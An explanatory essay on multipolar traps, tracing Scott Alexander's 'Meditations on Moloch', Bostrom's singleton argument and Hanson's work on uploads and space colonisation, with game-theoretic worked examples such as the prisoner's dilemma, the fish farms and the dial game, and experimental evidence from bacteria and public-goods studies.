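# Multipolar traps, Moloch and the Gardener: whether competition destroys what people value, and whether a single power could prevent it

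## The two texts and the ideas they start from

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) describes a colony of rats that settles on an island full of food and spends its spare time making art. The colony grows until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to forage then loses slightly fewer of its young than the others do. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it dies out.

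Alexander, an American blogger, uses the term "multipolar trap" for a situation in which several competitors can each gain by sacrificing a shared value, so they all sacrifice it and none ends up ahead. "Moloch" is his name for the force that such traps seem to exert, even though no one intends the result. Ten years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution among future digital minds might remove everything that makes their existence worth having.

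Both texts claim that competition, if it is hard enough and lasts long enough, gradually eliminates whatever does not help anyone win, including art, leisure, love and perhaps consciousness. They also claim that only a single controlling power with no rival to fear can stop this. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, for instance because treaties and laws might prevent this loss too, or because a permanent ruler might do more harm than competition.

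### Choice and selection

The simplest model of a trap is the prisoner's dilemma, which Alexander puts first in his list of examples. The police hold two suspects, A and B, in separate cells and offer both the same terms. The table shows the years in prison for each pair of choices.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 1, B 1 | A 10, B 0 |
| **A confesses** | A 0, B 10 | A 5, B 5 |

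If B stays silent, A goes free by confessing and serves one year by staying silent. If B confesses, A serves five years by confessing and ten by staying silent. Confessing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both confess and serve five years each, when they could have served one year each by staying silent.

Game theorists call the pair of confessions an equilibrium because neither suspect can do better by changing his own choice while the other's stays the same. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Both suspects would be better off if both stayed silent, but neither can bring that about alone. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, meaning that it benefits someone and harms no one. Alexander repeatedly uses the phrase "god's-eye view" for the perspective of an outsider, who can see at once what everyone should do even though no one inside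 the situation can achieve it alone.

The result depends on the numbers, and on the assumption that each suspect cares only about his own sentence. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* challenges that assumption, arguing that Alexander seems to suppose people are 100 per cent selfish, and that niceness can win if they are 95 per cent selfish. For a rough check against the table, suppose A counts each year that B serves as some fraction of a year of his own. If that fraction is above one ninth, A does best to stay silent when B does, and if B feels the same way, mutual silence is an equilibrium too. A fraction of one twentieth would not be enough with these prison sentences, though it would be if the reward for betrayal were smaller. Mutual confession also remains an equilibrium, because a suspect who expects betrayal still does better to confess. A little goodwill can therefore make mutual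 silence possible, but the suspects must also expect it of each other.

The rats' island, by contrast, changes through selection, which doesn't require any of them to reason. When types of agent multiply at different rates and pass their traits on, the faster type makes up a growing share of the total, whatever any individual wants. "Fitness" means how fast a type multiplies compared with its rivals in a given environment. The types can be animals, firms, states or ideas.

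If a small difference in fitness lasts, it can make a rare type common. A type that starts as one individual in a thousand and multiplies 1 per cent faster per generation than everyone else will make up half the population after about 700 generations. With human generations of 25 years, that takes more than 17,000 years, during which the environment will have changed many times. A population that copied itself daily would reach the same point in less than two years.

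Being fitter does not make something more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

Alexander's examples draw freely on both mechanisms, choice under bad incentives and selection, but a remedy for one may not work for the other. A binding promise can solve the two prisoners' problem because they are the only people involved. A pact among the island's artistic rats would fail because rats outside it would leave more descendants than those that kept it.

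### Hanson's uploads and the race for space

Both writers took the idea that technology could speed up selection from the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy a human brain into a computer before they learned to build an equally intelligent machine from scratch. Engineers would model how each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, behaves. They would then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. The resulting program, called an upload, would behave as the original person did. Hanson compares the procedure to moving software to a new machine without understanding how the software works.

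Hanson's economic argument starts from the fact that an upload can be copied. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and will agree to a copy of herself if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Copies need no childhood or training. If even a few such lawyers exist and no one stops them, they keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any of them will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of the one who will accept that lowest wage. The same happens in other trades. The people who multiply are the capable ones who value life even when it is hard and poor, so their values spread. Darwinian evolution, which had been too slow to keep up with a changing world, again strongly shapes what people want.

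Hanson did not see this as a disaster, because he expected total wealth to rise, and people with widely spread savings could grow richer while their wages fell. He recommended accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, rather than delaying or segregating them. His guess about the order of events has not held up, because AI systems built without copying a brain now do a great deal of skilled work, and no one has uploaded a human being. The reasoning about copying does not depend on that guess, since artificial intelligences could, as Bostrom noted, reproduce as quickly as uploads.

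Four years later, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applied selection to the settlement of space. In its model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies, and launch more seeds. No one can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists can choose how long to stay, how fast to fly and how sturdy to make their seeds. The distance between one landing and the next is *x*, the time between them is *T*, and *G* is the number of seeds a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next place. *G* equals *R*/(*CA*), where *R* is the colony's resources after fixed costs, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of launches needed for one seed to survive the trip. After long enough, the colonists at the very front of the wave are those who maximize the average speed *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or above.

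*G* settles at exactly 1, meaning that each colony at the front places one successful seed on average. If a colony there could place more than one, some of its descendants could trade the extra growth for speed and pull ahead. Losses between oases therefore cancel out the enormous growth at each oasis. Colonists who would rather stay and build something lasting fall behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire burning through the "cosmic commons", the unowned resources of space.

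He assumed the conditions that make this happen, including diverse or changeable values, independent colonies and a long enough race. He wanted only to know whether a wave of colonists could have passed through this part of the galaxy and left it looking as empty as astronomers find it, and he concluded that it could.

### Bostrom's conditional argument

Bostrom read the space paper early, and Hanson thanks him in it for comments. In a mailing-list post in November of the same year, Bostrom (1998) used the race Hanson described to explain his own term "singleton", which he said he was still trying to define well. He reasoned that a world that burned its resources in such a race did not have a singleton, however the term was defined, because the race was wasteful for everybody.

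A draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* was circulating by May 2001, and the essay appeared in 2004 in a collection of philosophical papers on death. It is a work of academic philosophy with a guarded conclusion. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, that evolution can be trusted to continue in a good direction because it has so far produced more complexity, knowledge and consciousness. He presents two scenarios in response, one in which competition among uploads eliminates conscious minds and one in which it leaves them nothing to do but work. He cites Hanson on both the economics of uploads and the colonisation race.

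Bostrom argues that if the default course of evolution leads to outcomes of this sort, then only a singleton could prevent them. He takes no position on whether evolution will lead there, and says there is no strong reason to believe either that it will or that it won't. He wants to replace confidence with agnosticism. He also does not conclude that anyone should start building a singleton, which might lower some risks and raise others, such as the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny.

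*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note published in 2006, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government would be one of many examples. Bostrom lists both dangers and advantages, and thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

His book *Superintelligence* came out on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)* entry. A superintelligence is a machine mind far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. The reviewer for Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014) thought it probable that machines more intelligent than any person who has ever lived would exist within the century, unless physical limits, a collapse of society or a decision to give up the technology prevented it. Such a machine might design a better one, which would design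 a better one again, so quickly that a single machine ended up far ahead of everyone else. This possibility matters for the argument about competition because a singleton could then arise without any treaty.

### Alexander's essay and the name Moloch

Alexander posted *Meditations on Moloch* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014, less than four weeks after Bostrom's book appeared. Many of his readers were rationalists, members of a loose online community who study probability, decision theory and the known errors of human judgement to reason better. The community formed in the late 2000s around the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, and later around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong. Many rationalists worried about advanced AI long before the subject was respectable.

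Some of the essay's ideas were already familiar there. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of a later book by Hanson, Alexander names Hanson as one of the strongest influences on his thinking since about 2008. Yudkowsky's "An Alien God" (2007) had compared evolution to Azathoth, the blind idiot god of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. LessWrong's *Eldritch Analogies* page groups it with Alexander's essay.

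One version of the essay opens by saying that Alexander had been reading *Superintelligence*, Allen Ginsberg's lines on Moloch, and a text by the philosopher Nick Land that month, and that he found the three connected. Land used the name "Gnon" for a natural order that punishes societies for defying it, and advised them to conform. Alexander accepts much of Land's description but rejects the advice, because he thinks conforming gives a society a little more time at best.

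In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a Canaanite god to whom people sacrifice children, and nineteenth-century writers used the word for any cause that demands too much of its followers. In "Howl", a poem of the mid-1950s, Ginsberg asks what destroyed the minds and imagination of his generation and answers "Moloch", a figure he assembles from factories, banks, prisons and armies. Commentators often take this Moloch for capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a large part of it but does not quite fit, and he returns to the bargain in the ancient story, in which people throw what they love most into the fire and receive power in exchange.

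He grants that nobody believes in the demon. He finds it useful to speak of the system as a person because doing so makes clear how little it resembles one, since no mind in it wants the result. But naming the system doesn't explain it. For each supposed case, someone still has to show who gains by sacrificing what, and why the losers cannot agree to stop.

Alexander's essay is written very differently from Bostrom's. It mixes game theory with poetry, a vision on a rooftop in Las Vegas and a quarrel with reactionary bloggers. In the version with the reading list, Alexander warns that anyone who wants something sober should go elsewhere. A Harvard course page describes the essay as part sociology and part "neoreligious manifesto". A researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, in a post titled *Moloch*, found it beautiful and disturbing and thought the institute might research the idea.

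Alexander's essay ends with a manifesto. He writes that "only another god can kill Moloch", by which he means a superintelligence that shares human values. He calls it a Gardener and asks his readers to help bring it about. Earlier in the essay, he describes Hanson's world of competing uploads as a nightmare and says Hanson is wrong not to call it one.

By this point Alexander has dropped Bostrom's "if" and holds that the traps will destroy human values unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it. Good evidence that competition usually spares what people care about would refute Alexander's claim but not Bostrom's conditional, whose condition would just not be met.

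## What a multipolar trap is

Alexander gives his general definition after listing fourteen examples. After a trap has closed, competitors stand about where they stood before relative to one another, but all of them are worse off in absolute terms. His example of factories that sew cheap garments illustrates the conditions one by one:

1. *Rivals compete for the same thing.* The factories compete for orders, which go to whoever sells most cheaply.
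2. *A rival can trade something else for more of it.* An owner who would like to pay decent wages can cut them and lower his price.
3. *Those who make the trade gain.* He takes orders from the other factories.
4. *The rest follow or disappear.* The other owners cut wages too, or they go bankrupt.
5. *The advantage cancels out.* Once every factory pays less, each has roughly the share of orders it started with.
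6. *The value stays lost.* An owner who goes back to the old wage has to charge more, and his orders go elsewhere.

Most of these conditions also hold when competition works well. The American economist Robert Frank, writing in the Taipei Times (2009), recalls Adam Smith's account of firms that copy each other's innovations until the extra profit is gone and consumers have all the gains. There too, firms must copy their rivals or fail, and none keeps its advantage. A trap differs because the competitors have given up something they valued more than anything they got for it.

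Whether a case is a trap therefore depends on whose losses count. When garment wages fall, shirts get cheaper and buyers gain, so not everyone is worse off. The workers lose pay, but if the owners never cared what their workers earned, they have given up nothing they value. The case is a trap for the owners only if they would have preferred an industry in which every owner paid higher wages.

One way to check for a multipolar trap is to ask whether the competitors would vote for a rule that bound them all. An owner who cuts wages today might gladly vote for a minimum wage, because it would also bind his rivals. When he sets wages inside the system, he has to take everyone else's choices as given. Voting on a rule that would change those choices too puts him closer to Alexander's god's-eye view.

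Families bidding for houses near good schools face the same split. If every family sends a second parent out to work, they all bid more for the same houses, and each ends up with the house it would have had anyway. The second job is a waste for the families as a group, but a single family can only choose between taking the job and losing the house. Nobody is making a mistake, so explaining the situation to them doesn't change it. Alexander makes the point with a modest utopia that anyone can think of and few people would object to: a world in which every country's army is half its present size and the savings go into infrastructure.

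### The fish farms

Alexander's clearest numerical example comes from an older political essay of his, reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that removes all of a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

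| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm without one | Profit of a farm with one | Profit of the whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

Whatever the others do, a farmer who switches off his filter gains $299, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together are $700 poorer. These figures match those in the FAQ, except that the FAQ rounds the farmer's gain to $300.

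In the story, a farmer named Steve switches off his filter first and earns $999. Others copy him. By the time 400 farms have switched off their filters, Steve earns $600, less than the $700 he earned at the start. He proposes a Filter Pact, and everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999. Alexander concludes that a self-interested farmer has some reason to sign such a pact but often a stronger reason to stay out and let the others sign.

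A large minority of the farms could gain by filtering together, even if the rest took advantage of them. If 301 farms ran filters and the other 699 did not, the 301 would earn $1 each, compared with nothing when everyone pollutes. But each member would gain $299 more by leaving, unless his departure ended the pact. In the FAQ, Steve solves the problem by declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening anyone who runs without a filter. A fine of $300 a month would be enough to deter them. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

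The farms fit Alexander's definition less neatly than they seem to. Steve's extra profit doesn't come from taking his neighbours' customers, and they would have the same reason to copy him even if every farm sold its fish in a different country. The farmers who keep their filters also don't die out at first. They start to lose money every month only when more than 700 farms pollute, and then they must eventually remove their filters or close.

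### The rats in numbers

On the rats' island, the types multiply at different rates. Let *p* be the share of rats that only forage, *q* the share that also make art, and *w* the number of surviving young a forager leaves for each one an artist leaves. Every generation multiplies the ratio of foragers to artists by *w*, so after *t* generations

*p*ₜ/*q*ₜ = (*p*₀/*q*₀) × *w*ᵗ.

Biologists use this formula for real populations. For example, *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies it to two strains of a bacterium that compete inside fruit-fly cells.

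Suppose that foragers start as 1 per cent of the rats and leave 5 per cent more young than artists do. The ratio of foragers to artists starts at 1/99, and the two types are equal when 1.05ᵗ = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. The foragers reach 10 per cent after about 50 generations and 99 per cent after about 188. After about 283 generations, only one of the ten thousand rats on Alexander's island would still be an artist. The island still feeds ten thousand, and as many young die in each generation as before.

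The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* explains that this holds when the advantage does not depend on how crowded the population is and the types do not affect each other. On the island, the advantage depends heavily on crowding, because making art does not reduce the number of young a rat has while food is plentiful. The count therefore starts only when the island is full. The calculation also assumes that the young take after their parents. If one in twenty of the foragers' young took up art, the foragers' advantage would disappear and they would never spread.

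This kind of trap can arise without minds. In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) produced one with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that secretes enzymes to digest protein outside its cell. Neighbouring cells can also feed on the digested protein. The researchers also used a mutant that saves resources by making no enzyme and grows on what the others digest. They kept the bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel where fresh food flows in at the same rate as culture flows out.

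In both runs with only enzyme-makers, the population density stayed steady for about eight days. When one cell in ten at the start was a mutant that made no enzyme, the mutants' share rose to about 80 per cent in three of the four runs, and those populations fell below detectable levels. In the fourth run the mutants became rarer, which the team traced to further mutations, but the density still dropped to about a sixth of that in the pure culture. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* had earlier predicted the collapse with a mathematical model in which the ratio of enzyme-makers to cheaters always falls, until too few enzyme-makers remain to feed either type and both die out. This outcome is worse than the one in Alexander's example, where the rats lose their art but survive.

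### Traps of choice and traps of replacement

The lake is a trap of choice, in which agents drop a value because they gain by doing so. The island is a trap of replacement, in which others who never had the value replace those who keep it. The difference shows if every agent who holds the value refuses to give it up. The thousand farmers would all keep their filters running, so there would be no trap on the lake. The island's artists would still disappear, because the calculation already assumes that they never abandon art.

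The damage is also harder to undo when competitors have been replaced. Polluting farmers still want clean water, and a fine could get them using their filters again within a month. Once the last artistic rat has died, free food would give the remaining rats spare time, but none of them would want to paint.

Many real cases combine the two. The owner of a garment factory may reluctantly cut wages because he fears being replaced, or he may refuse and lose the business to someone willing to cut them. An observer who sees only that wages have fallen cannot tell whether the original owners cut them or new owners took over. The difference matters because a law that rewarded good intentions would help only if some well-meaning owners were left.

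### Alexander's fourteen examples

In the first ten of Alexander's examples, competition is intense enough to strip values away until competitors are near subsistence. In the last four, some outside force, usually social stigma, holds competition back, and the system keeps working fairly well, but no one inside it can make an obvious improvement. The table applies the definition to each case.

| Example | What competitors want | What they give up | How the trap closes | Fit with the definition |
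|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prisoner's dilemma | A shorter sentence | The light sentence both could have had | Choice | Partial: no real rivalry |
| 2. Dollar auction | A dollar | The money they bid | Choice | Partial: one bidder ends ahead |
| 3. Fish farms | Profit | Clean water | Choice | Partial: little rivalry |
| 4. Rats | Surviving young | Art | Replacement | Good |
| 5. Capitalism | Customers | Decent wages | Both | Good, if owners value wages |
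| 6. Two-income trap | Houses near good schools | Time at home, financial security | Choice | Good |
| 7. Agriculture | Land and numbers | An easier, healthier life | Both | Uncertain |
| 8. Arms races | Security | Money for other public purposes | Both | Good |
| 9. Cancer | Copies of the cell | The body's health | Replacement | Poor |
| 10. Tax competition | Businesses | Taxes and regulations | Both | Good, if governments value them |
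| 11. Education | Jobs | Years and tuition fees | Choice | Good |
| 12. Science | Striking results | Reliable methods | Choice | Partial: no continuing decline |
| 13. Corporate welfare | Election or promotion | Public money | Both | Partial: no continuing decline |
| 14. Congress | Votes at home | The national interest | Both | Partial: no continuing decline |

In a dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay what they bid, but only the highest gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 90 cents and been outbid would rather bid again than lose the 90 cents, so the bids can climb far above a dollar. Both bidders then lose money, though the winner loses less because the dollar covers part of the winning bid.

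Cancer is the weakest of these examples. A tumour cell that copies itself faster than its neighbours replaces them and spreads through the body, but cells do not value anything, and the patient, who does, is not one of the competitors. The winning cells also die with the body, so the competition does not reach a stable state in which they are equals.

Farming peoples displaced foragers in much of the world, but agriculture was a trap only if foragers lived better than farmers, which Alexander leaves open. Most foraging groups also lost their land for good and did not end up on equal terms with the farmers.

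The last four examples differ from the first ten mainly in that nothing is getting steadily worse. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own produces fewer exciting results, and a journal that prints negative findings on its own looks duller than its rivals, so both keep their current practices. Small steps might still change these practices, for instance if researchers gave a little more credit to colleagues who are slightly stricter than average.

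Education seems to belong with the first group. On an LSE blog, Frank describes equally qualified applicants for a banking job. One who wears a £1,200 suit stands out among rivals in £500 suits, but if they all buy the more expensive suit, each has the same chance as before and less money. A degree works similarly when employers use it only to rank applicants. Students then give up years and fees for a ranking they could have had if no one had gone to college.

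### Neighbouring concepts

A *tragedy of the commons* occurs when each user of a shared resource gets the whole benefit of using it but bears only part of the damage. The FAQ cites the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. Fishermen knew the stock was in danger, but anyone who caught less would have left more for competitors. The lake is another example. A trap need not involve a shared resource, however, since competition among the garment factories drives down wages without using anything up.

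People can also fail to act together when they are not rivals. The FAQ describes a hypothetical firm with a million customers, each paying $100 a year, that makes $10 million from a practice all of them find appalling. More than 100,000 customers would have to leave before the practice became unprofitable, and each would pay $50 more elsewhere, so no one leaves. This is a failure of collective action but not a multipolar trap, because the customers are not competing with one another.

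An *arms race* is much closer to Alexander's concept. Frank uses the term "positional arms race" for spending that helps a competitor only if rivals do not match it. Large antlers help a male elk win fights over mates, so the trait spreads, although it harms elk as a group. La Vie des idées' *Challenging the Libertarian Mind*, a review of Frank's book on the subject, adds that people may recognize such a race and still be unable to slow it by acting alone, because anyone who cuts back loses. The review mentions a substantial tax as one way to slow everyone down together. The main difference is that an arms race escalates one kind of effort, while the process Alexander describes can move on to another value once the first is gone.

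A population is in the *Malthusian condition* when its average income is only just enough to live on. Alexander calls the rats' predicament a Malthusian trap because the condition and the trap occur together on the island. When the island is crowded, rats die for every hour spent on art, which gives the foragers their advantage. But people who are far from hunger can also be in a trap, such as the parents bidding for suburban houses, and a population can be poor and crowded without being in one if it has nothing left to trade away.

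### The country of electric shocks

Alexander introduces his subject with an example that does not fit his own definition, an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, all the other citizens must kill that person. Everyone hates the system but obeys because they expect the others to enforce it.

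People in this country shock themselves to avoid punishment, not to gain an advantage. If everyone stopped one morning, no one would have a reason to start again, so the citizens need only one coordinated change in what they expect of each other. The farmers on the lake need permanent enforcement, because each of them would be tempted to pollute again on the first day of clean water. The country's problem is better called a bad convention. Game theorists would say that the country has at least two equilibria and is stuck in the worse one.

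Jessica Taylor's dialogue *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023) gives a numerical example of a similar case. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature for all of them, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the dials. Everyone would like it cooler, but they all set their dials to 99, and if anyone chooses less, they all go to 100 in the next round. If one prisoner turns his dial down to 30, the temperature falls to 98.31 for one round and then rises to 100 for the next. If he stays at 30 while the others punish him, that next round is at 99.3. Either way he is worse off than if he had obeyed and the temperature had stayed at 99.

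The "folk theorems" of the title are results about games that the same players repeat without a known end. Roughly, they show that the threat of punishment can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour, provided each player does better on average than the worst the others could force on him. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* points out that the same mathematics allows good outcomes too. Two players in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can keep cooperating because each will punish betrayal. In the dial game, choosing 30 is best for each prisoner in any single round, so the temperature stays high only because of the threats, not because anyone is tempted to betray the others.

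The prisoners' agreement at 99 degrees is fragile because two rebels who act together bring the temperature down to 98.6, even while the other 98 punish them. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* argues that less extreme conventions should last better, and the arithmetic supports this. If the prisoners had settled on 80 degrees, with the same punishment, it would take 29 rebels acting together to do better. One reader of the explanatory post simulated agents that tended to adopt whichever strategy paid best, and in all ten runs they settled on 30 degrees. Because the agents began with a random mixture of strategies, this suggests that such a convention would seldom arise from a mixed start, but it is weak evidence of how easily people could leave one already in force.

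People enforce mildly harmful conventions in experiments. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) put volunteers in groups of four and let them pay money into a common pool. In one version, the group got back only 80 cents for every dollar paid in, so everyone was better off if nobody paid. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not fine each other and 3.4 units when they could. With fines, each player earned 10.8 units less over the whole game. Players mostly fined those who gave little.

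In a second experiment, the researchers asked other volunteers to judge the possible contributions, and more than half said it was very inappropriate to give nothing. Perhaps they carried over a habit of generosity from ordinary life, where giving usually helps. The harm was small, at 20 cents on the dollar, and even with fines most contributions stayed low. The results support the idea that punishment can sustain a wasteful custom, but they don't come close to showing that it could sustain eight hours of electric shocks.

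### Whether the idea is new

Some readers thought the essay only restated known game theory. In the comments on *Moloch*, a post by a researcher at Bostrom's institute, one reader objected that Alexander never used the word "externality", the economists' term for a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders. The researcher replied that the concept was wider than externalities. In one of Alexander's cases, a coffee plantation uses a pesticide that makes its customers ill, and the problem is that the customers don't know. Another reader was surprised to find no academic name for this exact pattern, and a third suggested Frank's "positional arms race".

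One summary of the essay described competitors who make sacrifices in a zero-sum contest and all end up worse off. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that this is impossible, because in a zero-sum game one side's loss is always another's gain. The contest for rank is zero-sum, since one competitor can rise only if another falls, but the situation as a whole is not, because the competitors give up something valuable in itself to compete.

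The charge is largely fair about the individual mechanisms. The prisoner's dilemma, the commons, natural selection and the positional arms race were familiar long before 2014, and Alexander himself had explained externalities in the FAQ, just before the lake example. He added a single description that covers them all and a forecast that the process will repeat, with one value after another, until competitors have traded away everything they can.

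No theorem in game theory implies that forecast. Given a set of payoffs, a game theorist can work out whether the farmers will keep their filters, but not how often such bargains will arise or whether something will stop people from taking them. Alexander's fourteen examples don't settle this either, because he picked them for being traps. To know how common traps are, one would also have to count the contests in which competitors kept what they valued.

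## What holds races to the bottom back, and what technology changes

Competition has not yet stripped most people of everything that doesn't help them win. They still make art, and most people in rich countries live far above subsistence. Alexander gives four reasons: excess resources, physical limits, contests that people win by serving others, and coordination. He calls the first three "bad reasons", and they do protect people only by accident, whereas people set up coordination on purpose.

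### Four restraints

Alexander thinks people today are like the first animals to find a dead whale on the sea floor. Those animals have more food than they could want, but others arrive, the fastest breeders multiply, and soon the whale is gone and the animals are hungry again. People, for now, have more than they need to survive, which leaves room for art, philosophy and love even where these don't help anyone compete. Zvi Mowshowitz, who later replied to Alexander, calls such room "slack".

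Alexander calls this period the "dream time", a name he takes from Hanson. In his 2009 blog post *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argued that people have been getting richer only because income has lately grown faster than population, and that this cannot last. Even if income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, but some groups, such as the Hutterites, a Christian sect, grow much faster than the people around them. Given enough time, such groups would outgrow any economy and bring average income back down to near subsistence.

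The calculation shows that growth must stop eventually, but not that it will stop soon. Hanson's conclusion also depends on people staying free to have as many children as they like, and he makes an exception for strong central control. One reader objected that this freedom would probably not last, because whoever was in charge would restrict reproduction wherever it began to cause problems.

Hanson and Alexander also disagree about how bad the end of the dream time would be. Hanson expects our poorer descendants to be "basically happy", while Alexander expects them to have lost most of what makes life worth living. Hanson chose the name because wealth lets people act on false beliefs and impractical values without suffering much for it. In *dreamtime drift* (2024), he wrote that the question of delusions had distracted him from thinking much about how behaviour might change during the dream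 time, or how painful a return to stronger selection might be.

Alexander's main example of a physical limit is a slave owner who tries to cut costs by denying his slaves food and sleep. They get less done, and whipping them doesn't help. Through trial and error, he finds that they work best when they are well fed, rested and have a little time to relax. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient owners often paid their slaves or let them buy their freedom, because fear is a poor way to get complicated work out of someone the owner can't watch all day. According to Moes, some owners in the American South tried similar arrangements, but officials stopped them for racist reasons. If Moes is right, competition would have made Southern slavery milder, and the government kept it cruel. But a limit of this kind only protects slaves from treatment that costs their owners money,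 and it leaves them enslaved.

Pregnancy is another physical limit. A woman can have about one baby every nine months, and each child then needs years of care, so even a sect that wants the largest possible families can grow only so fast.

Some contests also reward competitors for giving people what they want. Alexander describes an Ethiopian coffee plantation that is fighting other plantations for survival and would sacrifice almost anything for an advantage. But it can't let the coffee get too bad, or Americans would stop buying it, and it can't let pay and working conditions get too bad, or Ethiopians would stop working there. Competition therefore pushes it to look for better ways to attract customers and workers. Elections work similarly when candidates win by doing what voters want.

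Alexander thinks this arrangement is fragile, and he shows how small changes could break it:

- The plantations discover a pesticide that increases the harvest but makes customers ill, and the customers don't know.
- A baby boom leaves five people competing for each job, so the plantation can cut wages.
- Someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people do.
- A rare bird lives on the land, and neither the workers nor the customers care about it.

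In each case, the plantation competes just as hard as before, but it no longer needs to satisfy someone it harms. Alexander sees the same weakness in democracy. He thinks shorter prison sentences would be better policy, but politicians avoid them because a single murder by a released prisoner could end a politician's career.

In Alexander's account, coordination needs an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments use laws and police, but much smaller groups can coordinate too. If students competing for grades are tempted to cheat, for example, their school can punish cheaters and other students can shun them. But the people who run schools, companies and governments also compete for jobs and status, so their institutions can fall into traps of their own. This is partly why Alexander turns to a single power with no rivals.

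### How technology could weaken them

Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints. Stimulants and sedatives could get more work out of exhausted or frightened slaves, and tracking devices could stop them from running away. Robots that never need rest would make keeping slaves pointless.

The limit on births would not apply to uploads or other digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on Bostrom's website, points out that manufacturers can rapidly build hardware for more copies as long as the hardware earns back its cost. A population of uploads could therefore use up a surplus much faster than human families could. Uploading would then remove both the limit on births and the spare resources that hold races to the bottom back.

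Copying would also remove an obstacle that Alexander finds reassuring. Members of Quiverfull, a conservative Christian movement, try to have as many children as possible. If they started as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be a majority after three generations. But the movement admits in an article that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, fewer than two of each couple's eight children would stay, and the movement would shrink. An exact copy of a committed member would start out equally committed, so a movement that grew by copying would not face this loss in every generation.

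Automation could remove the need to satisfy workers. Alexander imagines robots that can do everything a person of below-average intelligence can, then everything a very clever person can, and finally everything anyone can. At each stage, employers have no reason to hire the people the robots can replace. Those people then lose their influence as customers too, because they have no wages to spend.

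People who lose their jobs can still be customers if they own shares or receive generous benefits. Alexander allows for both, though he expects only a few people to own the robots. Voters could demand that wealth be shared more widely, so much depends on whether elections still serve voters once employers no longer need their labor.

Alexander doubts that they will, because he expects technology to make persuasion more powerful whether or not the message is true. He argues that think tanks already look for better propaganda, while far fewer people work on helping the public reason well. In his worst case, a ruling party learns to produce unlimited charisma on demand and no longer needs to govern well to win.

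Technology also helps people coordinate, and Alexander gives the internet as an example. But he thinks coordination works only when those coordinating control most of the available force, and a superintelligence would have more power than everyone else combined. He also worries about systems designed so that no authority can trace or stop a sale. They may seem attractive while governments use their powers badly, but much less so after someone uses one to sell a biological weapon.

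### The argument as premises

The whole argument can be set out as follows:

1. When competition is intense, someone will take any available chance to trade a shared value for an advantage, and the others must follow or disappear.
2. Only the four restraints keep this from happening everywhere today.
3. New technology keeps creating more chances to make such trades.
4. Technology will also weaken or bypass the first three restraints.
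5. Coordination will not become strong enough to replace them, unless a single power with human values takes control.
6. Without such a power, competition will therefore eventually remove every value that does not help anyone win.

The first five statements are empirical. The sixth follows from them if the process has enough time, but Hanson and Alexander disagree about whether that outcome would be a disaster, which is a question of value.

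Premise 1 is true by definition inside a trap, but how often real contests work that way is an empirical question. Alexander supports premise 2 with examples but does not show that his list is complete. History supports premise 3 well. For instance, no country had to join a nuclear arms race before anyone could build nuclear weapons. But technology can also end a trap. If an inventor offered Alexander's fish farmers a filter that cost less than the $1 a month each of them loses to his own waste, each would save money by running it, even without a pact.

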